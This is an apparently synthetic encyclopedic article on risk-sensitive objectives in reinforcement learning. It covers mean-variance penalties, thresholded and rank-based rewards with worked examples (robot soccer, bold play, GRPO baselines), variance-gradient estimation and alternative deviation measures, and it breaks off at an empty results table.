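# Risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning

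## What is a risk-sensitive objective?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, usually a computer program, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Because chance affects almost every step, the same behaviour produces different totals on different runs. Standard methods aim for the highest average total. A risk-sensitive objective replaces that average with a number that also depends on how much the totals vary or how low the worst totals are.

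### The standard setting

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

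An episode is one run of a policy from start to finish, and its return is the total reward, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return is random, and the expected return, E[G], is its average over all the runs the policy could produce. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes E[G]. An objective that depends only on E[G] is risk-neutral.

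### Equal means, different returns

*Markov decision processes with risk-sensitive criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2024) compares two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, so a risk-neutral agent has no preference between them, but most people take the sure 50.

Policies in an MDP can also have the same expected return but different risk. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions, in which every policy has an expected return of zero. With γ = 1/2, always taking the riskier action gives a return distributed uniformly between −2 and 2. A reward of +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin at every step, produces this distribution. An agent might plan with a learned model of its environment that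 reproduces every policy's expected return but gets the spread wrong. Kastner and colleagues prove that such models guarantee optimal planning only for objectives that are increasing functions of the mean. For other objectives, the model must capture more of the return distribution.

This indifference is not always a mistake. Rigter grants that the expectation is enough for most applications, and fluctuations average out when a policy runs many times. Ten thousand independent plays of the first lottery bring in 500,000 on average with a standard deviation of about 22,000, which is close enough to certain for many purposes. The argument fails when no one receives the combined result of all the runs. In Rigter's example, an aggressive treatment plan may have the best outcome for most patients but harm a minority, and the good results of other patients don't make up for that harm. A designer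 may reasonably accept slightly worse results for the majority to avoid it.

An alternative is to keep optimizing the average and add large penalties for bad outcomes to the reward. Rigter objects that reward functions are already hard to design, and that adding penalties obscures what the algorithm is optimizing, especially when the original reward had a clear meaning.

### Three routes beyond the mean

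A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best number. Researchers in finance and control theory mostly define risk measures for losses, where lower is better, so the sign is reversed for returns. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) place the risk-averse approach between two older ones: risk-neutral design, which summarizes the future by its average, and worst-case design, which summarizes it by the most harmful outcome that the assumptions allow.

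One alternative to using the mean alone is to subtract from it a penalty that grows with the spread of outcomes, such as a multiple of the variance. The lottery has a standard deviation of about 218 and the sure payment has none, so the sure payment scores higher under any such penalty, however small.

The designer can instead apply a curved utility function to the return before averaging. If the utility is the square root, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.58, and the sure payment has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. A sure payment of only 2.5 would have the same utility as the lottery, and economists call that amount the lottery's certainty equivalent. If the utility is the square, which curves the other way, the certainty equivalent rises to about 224 and the objective becomes risk-seeking.

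The last approach keeps the returns unchanged but gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. For example, averaging only the worst half of outcomes gives 0 for the lottery and 50 for the sure payment.

The three measures agree here because the example is simple. They disagree when a policy's outcomes vary widely but the worst are harmless, or when outcomes vary little apart from a rare disaster. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) distinguishes tail measures, which concern the worst outcomes, from variance control, which reduces variability in general. According to the same paper, practitioners in manufacturing still favour variance because it matches what engineers mean by process variability. Any of these measures can serve as the objective itself or as a constraint on an otherwise risk-neutral objective. Prashanth and Fu (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement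 Learning*, concentrate on constraints, partly because a limit such as "keep the chance of a delay over an hour below 1%" is easier to choose sensibly than an abstract coefficient of risk aversion.

### Three properties of a risk measure

A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probabilities of the returns, not on how the returns came about. For example, if one policy earns 10 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, and another earns 0 on heads and 10 on tails, their returns have the same distribution, so a law-invariant measure gives them the same value. A rule that averaged as though heads had probability 0.7 would give 7 to the first policy and 3 to the second, so it would not be law-invariant. Early work in finance allowed for such rules. Reinforcement learning mostly excludes them by defining risk measures on distributions, as Kastner and colleagues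 do.

Stochastic dominance ranks one distribution above another without assuming a particular attitude to risk. One distribution dominates another (to the first order) if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level. Suppose that on the same coin flip, one policy earns 4 on heads and 10 on tails, while a second earns 8 on heads and 2 on tails. The first policy dominates even though the second earns more on heads. The first has a 100% chance of reaching 4 against the second's 50%, an equal chance of reaching 8, and a 50% chance of reaching 10 against none.

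If one distribution dominates another, a monotone measure never ranks the first below the second. Mean minus variance, one of the most popular objectives, violates this condition. A coin toss between returns of 1 and 5 is never worse than a sure return of 1, and half the time it is better. But the coin toss has mean 3 and variance 4, so it scores −1, while the sure return scores 1. Rigter similarly objects that lowering the cost of every possible outcome can worsen a mean-variance score.

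Many authors instead define monotonicity outcome by outcome, requiring that if one return is at least as high as another in every outcome, its value is at least as high. For law-invariant measures the two definitions are equivalent, and the coin example shows why. If we swap the dominant policy's payments, so that it earns 10 on heads and 4 on tails, its distribution stays the same and so does its value, but it now earns more than the rival on both heads (10 against 8) and tails (4 against 2). *Monetary Risk Measures* (Jia, Xia and Zhao, 2020) states the general result for measures that are monotone outcome by outcome and move one for one with any sure payment, on a probability space rich enough to carry a continuous random variable. Such a measure is law-invariant exactly when it respects first-order dominance. *Law-Invariant Return and Star-Shaped Risk Measures* (2023) notes that respecting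 dominance implies law invariance more generally, because two identical distributions dominate each other and must therefore have equal value.

Dominance leaves many pairs unranked. The sure 50 has the better chance of reaching 10 and the lottery has the better chance of reaching 100, so neither dominates. Second-order dominance is a weaker condition that does rank this pair. It requires one option's average over the worst fraction of its outcomes to be at least as high as the other's, for every fraction up to the whole distribution. The sure 50 meets this condition, so every agent with an increasing, concave utility function will rank it at least as high as the lottery. When second-order dominance leaves a pair unranked, the ranking can depend on the choice of risk measure.

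### Randomness in the world and uncertainty about it

A return can be uncertain for two reasons, which *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates with a biased coin whose probability of heads, p, the learner does not know. The learner's uncertainty about p is called epistemic, and it shrinks as the learner sees more flips. For a coin that is close to fair, the typical error in the estimate of p is about 0.05 after a hundred flips and 0.005 after ten thousand. The randomness of each flip is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it stays the same however many flips the learner has seen.

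Most risk-sensitive objectives address aleatoric uncertainty. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) regard this as the wrong emphasis for applications such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Robust methods partly address this concern by optimizing for the worst model in a plausible set, though they are usually risk-neutral about the randomness within each model. Rigter applies a tail measure to both kinds of uncertainty at once by treating the unknown environment as another random draw. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's point is a good one for cars, but more knowledge does not prevent every bad bet, because an agent that knows the odds exactly can still take one if its objective favours it.

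### How training works

Many current methods train by policy gradient, where the policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters. Training samples a batch of episodes from the current policy, scores each one, and shifts the parameters to make actions in high-scoring episodes more probable and those in low-scoring episodes less probable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the update as proportional to the score times ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in parameter space that makes action a more likely in state s. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the score, such as the batch average, to reduce noise. The same loop trains language models. The policy is the model, the action is its answer to a prompt, and in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the baseline comes from other answers to the same prompt. The two lotteries show that this update compares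 actions by their mean score. With a baseline of 50, a hundred plays of the risky lottery produce about five wins, each raising its probability with weight 950, and ninety-five losses, each lowering it with weight 50. Both totals are 4750, so they cancel. The sure payment equals the baseline and has no effect on the update, so on average training moves toward neither lottery.

### A short history

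Daniel Bernoulli discussed the gap between a gamble's mean and its worth in 1738, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern form in 1944. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952 weighed an investment's mean return against its variance. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought exponential utility to MDPs in 1972, in a paper that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz credit with coining the term "risk-sensitive Markov decision process". According to Wang and Chapman, Matthias Heger introduced several risk measures to machine learning in 1994. In finance, Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed axioms for a sound risk measure in 1999, and soon afterwards Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev put conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, in a form suited to optimization. For decades computer scientists worked on reinforcement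 learning while control theorists worked on risk-sensitive MDPs, and Prashanth and Fu describe the two communities as largely separate. Deep learning brought distributional methods, which learn the whole distribution of returns, although *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) notes that they typically still maximize the mean. Other deep-learning methods optimize a risk measure directly. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) does this for a broad class of measures that includes CVaR, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses neural networks to optimize Howard and Matheson's exponential utility on continuous tasks.

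### When the reward itself invites a gamble

The discussion so far treats the return as the quantity that matters, but the return often stands in for an underlying score, from which it is computed by a pass mark or a ranking. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a score of 60 or more and 0 for anything less. A policy that always scores 59 gets no reward. One that scores 60 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise gets 0.1 on average, so a risk-neutral agent will choose it. The agent is gambling in the sense that it accepts a worse distribution of scores because the reward is higher for a score of 60 but no lower for a score of 0 than for 59. A designer could try to prevent this by applying risk aversion to either the score or the reward. These are very different choices, because the reward doesn't distinguish a score of 59 from a score of 0. Do risk-sensitive objectives stop an agent from gambling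 when the reward rule encourages it?

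## Why do thresholded and relative rewards produce gambling?

An agent that is risk-neutral about its reward can be strongly risk-seeking about the score that determines the reward. For example, a test might be marked out of 10 with a pass mark of 8, and the agent might get a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. A risk-neutral agent would then reject a certain score of 6 in favour of a gamble that scores 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's mean score is only 4, but it passes 40% of the time, while a score of 6 never passes.

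This kind of reward, which depends only on whether the score reaches a fixed level, is called a thresholded reward. Its expected value is P(X ≥ 8), where X is the score. This equals the expected utility of the score under a utility function that is 0 below 8 and 1 from 8 upward. An agent below 8 loses no reward if its score falls further, so it has an incentive to gamble. An agent that is sure of an 8 has the opposite incentive. It will refuse any gamble between 7 and 10, however good the odds, because any chance of a 7 lowers the pass rate.

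The reward never falls as the score rises, so a policy that is worse by first-order dominance can't have a higher pass rate. The gamble is worse than the sure 6 by second-order dominance, and the agent prefers it only because it is more likely to reach 8.

Where the threshold is set can determine whether an agent plays safe or gambles. Corlay and Sibel (2023), in *Minimizing the Outage Probability in a Markov Decision Process*, use the example of a robot that collects cans. When its battery is low, it can wait, which earns 0.4 per step, or search, which earns 0.9 with probability 0.8 and otherwise earns −1 because someone has to rescue it. With a discount factor of 0.8, waiting forever returns 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. Searching returns 3.18 on average but sometimes less than 2. To maximize its chance of a return above 1.8, the robot should wait. If the threshold is 2.2, it should search, because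 waiting can never reach that.

### Robot soccer

When the score builds up over time, an agent can adjust its risk-taking as it goes. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, worked out the best way to do this in a simplified game of robot soccer. At each time step the team scores, concedes or does neither, and its only decision is which of three plays to use:

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | Neither | Mean change in goal difference |
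|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 |

A team that maximized its expected goal difference would play the balanced strategy at every step. But the team's aim is to win, so McMillen and Veloso define the "true reward" as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

This reward depends on every goal in the game, while the reward in an MDP may depend only on the current state and action. McMillen and Veloso therefore add the number of steps left and the goal difference so far to the state. The original transition probabilities stay the same, and each step reduces the time left by one and updates the goal difference. All rewards are zero until time runs out, when the agent receives 1, 0 or −1 according to the final goal difference. A policy that maximizes the expected reward in this larger MDP also maximizes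 the expected true reward in the game. Because the time left always decreases, a planner can work backward from the final states, computing each state's value once.

The last two steps show where the advantage comes from. With one step left and the team a goal behind, the offensive play has a 25% chance of a tie, so its expected reward is −0.75, against −0.95 for balanced and −0.99 for defensive. With the team a goal ahead, the expected reward is 0.98 for defensive, 0.95 for balanced and only 0.5 for offensive. In a tied game with two steps left, the balanced play gives the team a 5% chance of taking a lead worth 0.98 and a 5% chance of falling into a deficit worth −0.75. The expected reward is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75, or about 0.01. The balanced play is equally likely to put the team ahead or behind, but the team has a small edge because it can then switch to defensive play when ahead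 or offensive play when behind.

This edge grows over 120 steps. The optimal policy attacks when the team is well behind, defends when it is well ahead and plays balanced when the scores are close. As time runs out, it switches at smaller deficits and leads. The team wins about 50% of its games, ties 15% and loses 35%, for an expected true reward of 0.1457. If it always plays balanced, it wins 44.2%, ties 11.6% and loses 44.2%. The optimal policy wins more often but has a negative mean goal difference, because attacking and defending both lose goals on average. Some of its defeats are heavy, but they count the same as narrow ones.

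McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random MDPs with the same structure. They drew the opponent's chance of scoring uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and set the team's chance at 90% to 100% of that, so the team was the weaker side whatever it did. Policies that maximized expected goal difference had a mean true reward of −0.0659. Policies that maximized expected true reward averaged 0.1971, so the weaker team won more often than it lost. The opponent is fixed in the model, but a real opponent could adapt.

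Most of the benefit comes late in the game. On 60 of the random MDPs, the optimal policies averaged 0.1699. A simpler method that maximized expected goal difference until 80 steps remained, and only then accounted for the result, still averaged 0.1612.

### Bold play

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a purer version of the problem, in which a gambler must reach a target by placing bets that lose money on average. Schweinsberg (2018) states their result in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. The gambler has a fortune between 0 and 1 and wants to reach 1. Each bet pays even money and wins with the same probability, which is below 1/2, and the gambler may stake any amount up to their current fortune. The chance of reaching 1 is highest under "bold play", which means always staking the whole fortune, or just enough to reach 1 if that is less.

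Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* derives formulas that show how much bet size affects the chance of reaching a target. A bet on red at an American roulette wheel wins 18 times in 38. A gambler who has $50 and needs $100 will succeed 47.4% of the time by staking it all at once, but only about 0.5% of the time by betting $1 at a time. The gambler ends with either $100 or nothing, so the chance of success is the mean final fortune divided by 100. Every dollar staked loses about 5 cents on average. Staking the $50 at once therefore loses $2.63 on average, while betting $1 at a time takes about 940 bets and loses $49.49.

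The theorem assumes that there is no deadline and that the odds are against the gambler. When w is above 1/2, the smallest permitted bet is best, as *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) also notes, because the favourable odds are more likely to prevail over many small bets. Bold play may also not be optimal when the chance of winning depends on the gambler's fortune. If stakes are capped at 1/n of the target, for a whole number n of at least 3, staking as much as the cap allows remains optimal. But Schweinsberg proves that when the cap is an irrational fraction of the target, the gambler can do better from some starting fortunes by staking slightly less. So a target calls for large risks mainly when the agent has no reliable way to reach it, and a roulette player who did not need $100 would do best to keep the $50.

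### Prizes for the best score

A relative reward depends on how a score compares with the scores of others. Suppose an agent faces nine rivals whose scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and only the highest score wins a prize. A score of x beats all nine with probability x⁹, so a guaranteed score of 0.6 wins about 1% of the time. A gamble that scores 0.95 with probability one half and 0 otherwise wins about 32% of the time, although its mean score is only 0.475. The curve x⁹ is almost flat at low scores and steep near 1, so the relative reward acts like a threshold with a gradual cutoff.

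The incentive depends on how the prizes are divided. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, give a general formula for the expected reward of a score y against n − 1 uniform rivals. It multiplies the prize for each rank k by the chance of finishing there:

Σₖ Rₖ · C(n − 1, k − 1) · yⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − y)ᵏ⁻¹

If the top five of the ten contestants receive equal prizes, the sure 0.6 wins a prize about 73% of the time, against 50% for the gamble, so the agent plays safe. If the prizes instead fall by equal steps from first place to last, the expected prize rises linearly with the score, so the agent ranks its options by their mean score. The relationship is linear only because the rivals' scores are uniform. If all nine rivals scored between 0.7 and 0.8, a sure 0.6 would always come last, while the gamble would come first half the time. The agent would then gamble even with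 evenly spaced prizes.

Competition can also lead players to gamble. In the model in *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012), each player watches a private, randomly moving fortune and decides when to stop. A player whose fortune reaches zero is out, and the highest final fortune wins the only prize. Their formula for the equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, implies extreme results even when the gamble is fair. If ten players start with 100 each, their mean final fortune is still 100, but the median is about 2 and the highest possible is 1,000. Players keep gambling even when fortunes drift downward on average. Expected losses are largest when the downward drift is only slight, because players are then willing to continue for a long time. Seel and Strack note that rewarding absolute success could avoid this behaviour. Nutz and Zhang consider many prize schemes,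 including winner-takes-all, and show that more unequal prizes produce a riskier spread of final fortunes.

### Ranks and group baselines

Language model training often compares several answers to the same prompt, much like a contest. Whether this rewards gambling depends on how the comparison affects the reward. GRPO uses the answers' average reward as its baseline, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as an otherwise ordinary policy gradient.

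A baseline b that doesn't depend on the action has no effect on the expected update. Its contribution is the sum over actions of π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a), which equals b times the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, but *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that for ordinary rewards this shortens the expected update without changing its direction.

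The contest options show the difference. If the reward is the score itself and the baseline is 0.5, the sure 0.6 gets 0.1 after subtraction. The gamble gets 0.45 half the time and −0.5 the other half, for an average of −0.025. The gap is 0.125, exactly the difference between the mean scores, and any other baseline would leave the same gap. Training favours the sure 0.6, whereas a prize for first place would favour the gamble. (The usual version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can change the objective.)

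Other methods do reward rank. One baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) rewards each answer with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins against other answers to the same prompt. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer in a group a training weight of +2, the worst −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. There is a good reason to discard the size of the scores, because the models that produce them learn from human choices between pairs of answers and so are often better at telling which answer is preferable than by how much. In the paper's experiments, GOPO reached higher scores than GRPO during training.

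A drawback of the rank-based update is that it doesn't depend on the margin of a win or loss. If the other answers in a group all score between 0.7 and 0.8, an answer that always scores 0.6 gets −2. An answer that scores either 0.95 or 0 with equal probability gets +2 or −2, for an average of 0, so the update favours the gamble.

When an answer's reward depends on the rest of the group, subtracting the group's average reward is no longer neutral. Gao and colleagues show that, with K answers, the expected update gives a weight of −1/(K − 1) to each answer's effect on the others' rewards. An answer therefore gains credit for lowering the others' rewards, as in a zero-sum tournament. When the rewards are win rates within the group, their total is fixed, so no policy can raise the average. The update still pushes the model to beat its own other answers, and the baseline strengthens that push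 by a factor of K/(K − 1).

### When gambling is the right policy

The designer wants the agent to gamble when the differences that the reward ignores don't matter. In a knockout match, losing by five goals is no worse than losing by one. *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems* (McMillen, 2009) applies the same method to a system that must transcribe every word of a document before a deadline. If a partial transcript is useless, the system should take more risks when it falls behind. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) considers a traveller who must arrive within a time budget and so wants the route with the best chance of being on time, even if another is faster on average. Winner-takes-all prizes can also be appropriate, for example when a firm holds a design competition and will build only the winning design. Nutz and Zhang prove that, in their model, giving the whole prize to the winner maximizes the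 expected quality of the best entry.

Gambling is a problem when the mark or rank is a proxy for quality and scores below it affect someone. If people use all of the agent's work in the opening example, switching to the gamble lowers the average quality they receive from 6 to 4. But the pass rate rises from 0 to 40%, so a designer who watches only the pass rate will see an improvement. Seel and Strack's fund managers create a similar problem because they risk investors' money to compete for a bonus.

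Go programs such as AlphaGo were trained only to win, so points beyond the winning threshold earned them nothing. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), such programs choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by small margins. This does no harm in a tournament, but it makes the programs less useful to people who want to learn good moves. In *SAI* (2019), two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by the Go program SAI, playing for high scores, and 20 by another program, Leela Zero. They found no inferior moves by the winner in 90% of SAI's games and 55% of Leela Zero's, although Leela Zero had won more games overall.

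Rewarding the points margin instead of the result would restore the missing information, but the 2018 paper notes that this makes Go programs less robust. KataGo, the Go program in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller, bounded bonus for points, centred on the margin it currently expects. Likely gains of a few points therefore increase the expected bonus, but a small chance of a huge margin adds little to it.

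## What does penalizing variance do?

The mean-variance objective scores a policy by E[G] − λVar(G), where G is the return and λ sets how much expected return to trade for lower variance. The constrained form maximizes E[G] while keeping Var(G) at or below a limit. Algorithms usually turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust λ during training, raising it while the variance is too high and lowering it otherwise.

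The right λ depends on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the mean grows by a factor of 10 and the variance by a factor of 100, so λ must be divided by 10 to keep the same policy optimal. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *An Alternative to Variance* that rescaling the rewards without adjusting λ can change which policy is best.

### Two kinds of variance

Some methods penalize the variance of the whole return. Others penalize the variance of the rewards at individual steps, a measure that Lorenzo Bisi and colleagues proposed in 2020 and called "reward volatility".

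Prashanth and Fu compare a policy that costs 0 at every step with one whose costs alternate between 100 and −100. Both have a long-run average cost of zero, so the variance of that average is zero for both. The per-step variance, however, is 0 for the first and 10,000 for the second. That difference matters if the swings themselves do harm, for example to a firm that could run out of cash.

But rewards can also differ from step to step without any risk. Suppose a route through a maze always gives ten rewards of −1 and then 10 at the goal. Its return never varies, but the variance of its per-step rewards is 10. Luo and colleagues point out that raising the goal reward to 20 increases this variance to about 36.4, although the route is as safe as before.

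Per-step variance can also fail to reflect risk in the return. In the earlier coin example, a fresh flip at every step pays +1 or −1, and with γ = 1/2 the return has a variance of 4/3. If a single flip at the start fixes all the rewards at +1 or all at −1, the return is 2 or −2 and its variance is 4. The per-step variance is 1 in both cases. Var(G) is still at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², which is 4 here.

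Reward volatility is popular because ordinary algorithms can optimize it. They replace each reward r with r − λ(r − y)², where y is the current average reward per step, and update y as the policy improves. But this replacement can teach an agent to avoid the goal. If each step earns −1, an agent that has not yet found the goal averages −1 per step. With λ = 0.1, a goal reward of 20 then becomes 20 − 0.1 × 21², or about −24, while an ordinary step still earns −1. In Luo and colleagues' maze tests, a method of this kind found the safe route when the goal reward was 20 but not when it was 40.

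### Learning the variance of the return

To learn the variance of the whole return, an agent can track the average squared return alongside the average return, an approach that goes back to Matthew Sobel's work in 1982. The return from a state is G = r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state, so G² = r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′². Writing J(s) for the expected return from state s and U(s) for the expected squared return gives

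U(s) = E[r² + 2γr·J(s′) + γ²U(s′)].

After each step, the agent moves its estimate of U(s) slightly toward the value in brackets, computed from the reward and next state it just observed. The variance is then U(s) − J(s)². With a fresh coin flip at every step, J is 0 and the equation becomes U = 1 + U/4, which gives the correct variance of 4/3.

This recursion evaluates a given policy. Finding the best policy is much harder (NP-hard in general) because the choice that looks best from a later state may not be best for the whole return.

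### The double-sampling problem

Policy-gradient methods avoid exact planning and improve the policy in small steps. They need the gradient of the variance, which is

∇E[G²] − 2E[G]∇E[G].

The first term is easy to estimate. For each episode, let ω be the sum of ∇ log π over the actions taken. The average of G²ω estimates ∇E[G²], just as the average of Gω estimates ∇E[G].

The second term multiplies two expectations, and estimating both from the same episode biases the result because the same randomness affects both factors. With a single episode, the estimate becomes G²ω − 2G × Gω = −G²ω. On average, this is the negative of the gradient of E[G²], so an agent using it to reduce variance would instead increase its squared returns.

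Double sampling solves this by estimating E[G] from one set of episodes and ∇E[G] from another. Luo and colleagues do this in one of their baselines by splitting each batch in half. Methods that update the policy after every episode can instead keep a running estimate of E[G] and change the policy more slowly than the estimate. The estimate then comes mostly from earlier episodes, when the policy was nearly the same.

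*A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2018) removes the product. It uses the fact that Var(G) is the smallest value of E[(G − y)²] over all numbers y. For a fixed y, each episode has its own score, G − λ(G − y)², so one sample is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and moving y toward the mean return.

### An algorithm step by step

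Prashanth and Fu describe an algorithm for the constrained problem. They write it for costs; for rewards, with a variance limit v, each round works as follows:

1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for each policy parameter. Run the current policy, and also a copy whose parameters have all moved by a small amount δ in the chosen directions.
2. Estimate J and U for both policies with the recursions above.
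3. Compare the two policies to estimate the gradients. If δ = 0.1 and J rises from 5.0 to 5.2, the estimated derivative is 2 for each parameter that moved up and −2 for each that moved down. Do the same for U. A single estimate is crude, but over many random choices the errors tend to cancel.
4. Move the policy parameters in the direction ∇J − λ(∇U − 2J∇J).
5. Add a small multiple of U − J² − v to λ, without letting λ fall below zero.

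The estimates of J and U change fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and λ changes slowest. Each update can therefore treat the slower quantities as fixed and the faster ones as having converged.

A direct formula for ∇U exists, but it requires the gradient of J at every state that might come next. The comparison in step 3 needs only two runs, however many parameters the policy has. But dividing by a small δ magnifies any error in J and U, so the runs must get longer as δ shrinks. The algorithm also guarantees only a local optimum.

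### Good surprises count as risk

As noted earlier, the mean-variance objective is not monotone, so even a perfect algorithm can choose a dominated option. Suppose one option pays 0 for certain and another pays 0 or 10 with equal chance. The second has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with λ = 0.5 it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. The agent takes the certain 0, although the other option never pays less and sometimes pays more. A constraint that limits the variance to 20 leads to the same choice. Raising the prize to 100 lowers the second option's score to 50 − 1,250 = −1,200.

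This happens because variance treats outcomes above the mean the same as outcomes below it. Slightly improving an outcome x changes the score in proportion to 1 − 2λ(x − E[G]). This is negative when x is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, so improving such an outcome lowers the score. For λ = 0.5, the threshold is one point above the mean.

Penalizing variance can make an agent avoid reward in a task with many steps. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) discusses earlier work showing that, when rewards are never negative, an optimal mean-variance policy must minimize its future expected reward once it has collected enough. Under such a policy, an agent that gets lucky early will deliberately do badly for the rest of the episode.

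### Other penalties

Several other penalties reduce or remove this flaw. The table applies each to the option that pays 0 or 10. The last column gives the values of λ for which the objective never ranks a dominated option above the option that dominates it.

| Penalty | Definition | Value for 0 or 10 | Agent prefers a certain 0 if | Respects dominance if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Mean squared distance from the mean | 25 | λ > 0.2 | Never guaranteed |
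| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance | 5 | λ > 1 | Never guaranteed |
| Semi-variance | As variance, but outcomes above the mean count as 0 | 12.5 | λ > 0.4 | Never guaranteed |
| Semi-deviation | Square root of the semi-variance | 3.54 | λ > 1.41 | λ ≤ 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | Mean distance from the mean | 5 | λ > 1 | λ ≤ 1/2 |
| Gini deviation | Half the mean distance between two independent returns | 2.5 | λ > 2 | λ ≤ 1 |
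| Shortfall | Mean distance below a fixed target (here 5) | 2.5 | Never | Always |

Penalizing semi-variance, which counts only deviations below the mean, can still lower an option's score when its larger payoff increases. The increase raises the mean, which leaves the bad outcome further below it. With λ = 0.5, the option that pays 0 or 10 scores −1.25, and raising the 10 to 20 lowers its score to −15. Baier and colleagues show that for every positive λ there are tasks in which the best policy under a semi-variance penalty still minimizes reward after a good run.

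Semi-variance can also make it optimal to randomize. In another of their examples, the agent chooses between a guaranteed 40 and a gamble that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. With λ = 0.01, the best policy takes the gamble about 21% of the time. Under a variance penalty, there is always an optimal policy in this example that doesn't randomize.

Mean absolute deviation grows in proportion to distance from the mean rather than the square of that distance. Baier and colleagues prove that when the penalty weight λ is at most 1/2, an optimal policy can keep maximizing reward after a good run, but that for any larger λ this is not true in some tasks. The optimal policy may again need to randomize, and computing it involves a quadratic program that can be exponentially larger than the original task.

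When the penalty is the Gini deviation, the objective is a weighted average of the return's quantiles. The weight falls steadily from 1 + λ for the worst outcome to 1 − λ for the best. As long as λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so improving an outcome can't lower the objective. The Gini deviation also scales linearly with rewards, whereas the gradient of the variance contains squared returns, which can make training unstable when rewards are large.

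Luo and colleagues compared four variance-based methods with a Gini method in a lunar-lander simulation where a successful landing earned 100 points. Landing on the right side added random noise to the reward, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 90, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left. None of the variance-based methods learned a reasonable policy. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often, but it needs a batch of episodes for each update, 30 in this test.

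A broader comparison, *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers nine penalties. Variance-based penalties again made training unstable. The Gini deviation and the gap between the mean and the average of the worst outcomes both performed consistently well. Mean absolute deviation was also competitive, although its gradient still requires double sampling.

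The shortfall penalty avoids the flaw for every λ because the target stays fixed when good outcomes improve. Unlike a pass mark, it also distinguishes a small shortfall from a large one. It is easier to compute because the agent only has to track its accumulated reward up to the target. Baier and colleagues solved a model with about 18 million states and a target of 13 in roughly 40 minutes. However, the designer has to choose the target, and the agent is indifferent to risk among outcomes above it.

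### When variance is a reasonable choice

Penalizing variance suits process control, where inconsistency is a problem in itself. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* studies the manufacture of superconducting wire. The quality measure is the critical current, the most current the wire can carry without resistance. A high critical current is desirable, but when it varies along the wire, less of the wire meets the specification.

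The researchers built a simulator from 58,240 sensor measurements, covering 970 minutes of real production. The agent adjusts the current and voltage of a heater, and its reward is the predicted critical current plus noise. The noise increases near the limits of the heater's range and after abrupt adjustments. The researchers set its size by hand, so the experiment tests whether the agent can avoid a known source of variation. They trained ten agents for each λ and ran each agent for 40 test episodes:

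| λ | Mean critical current (A) | Standard deviation of current late in the episode (A) | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Mean of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
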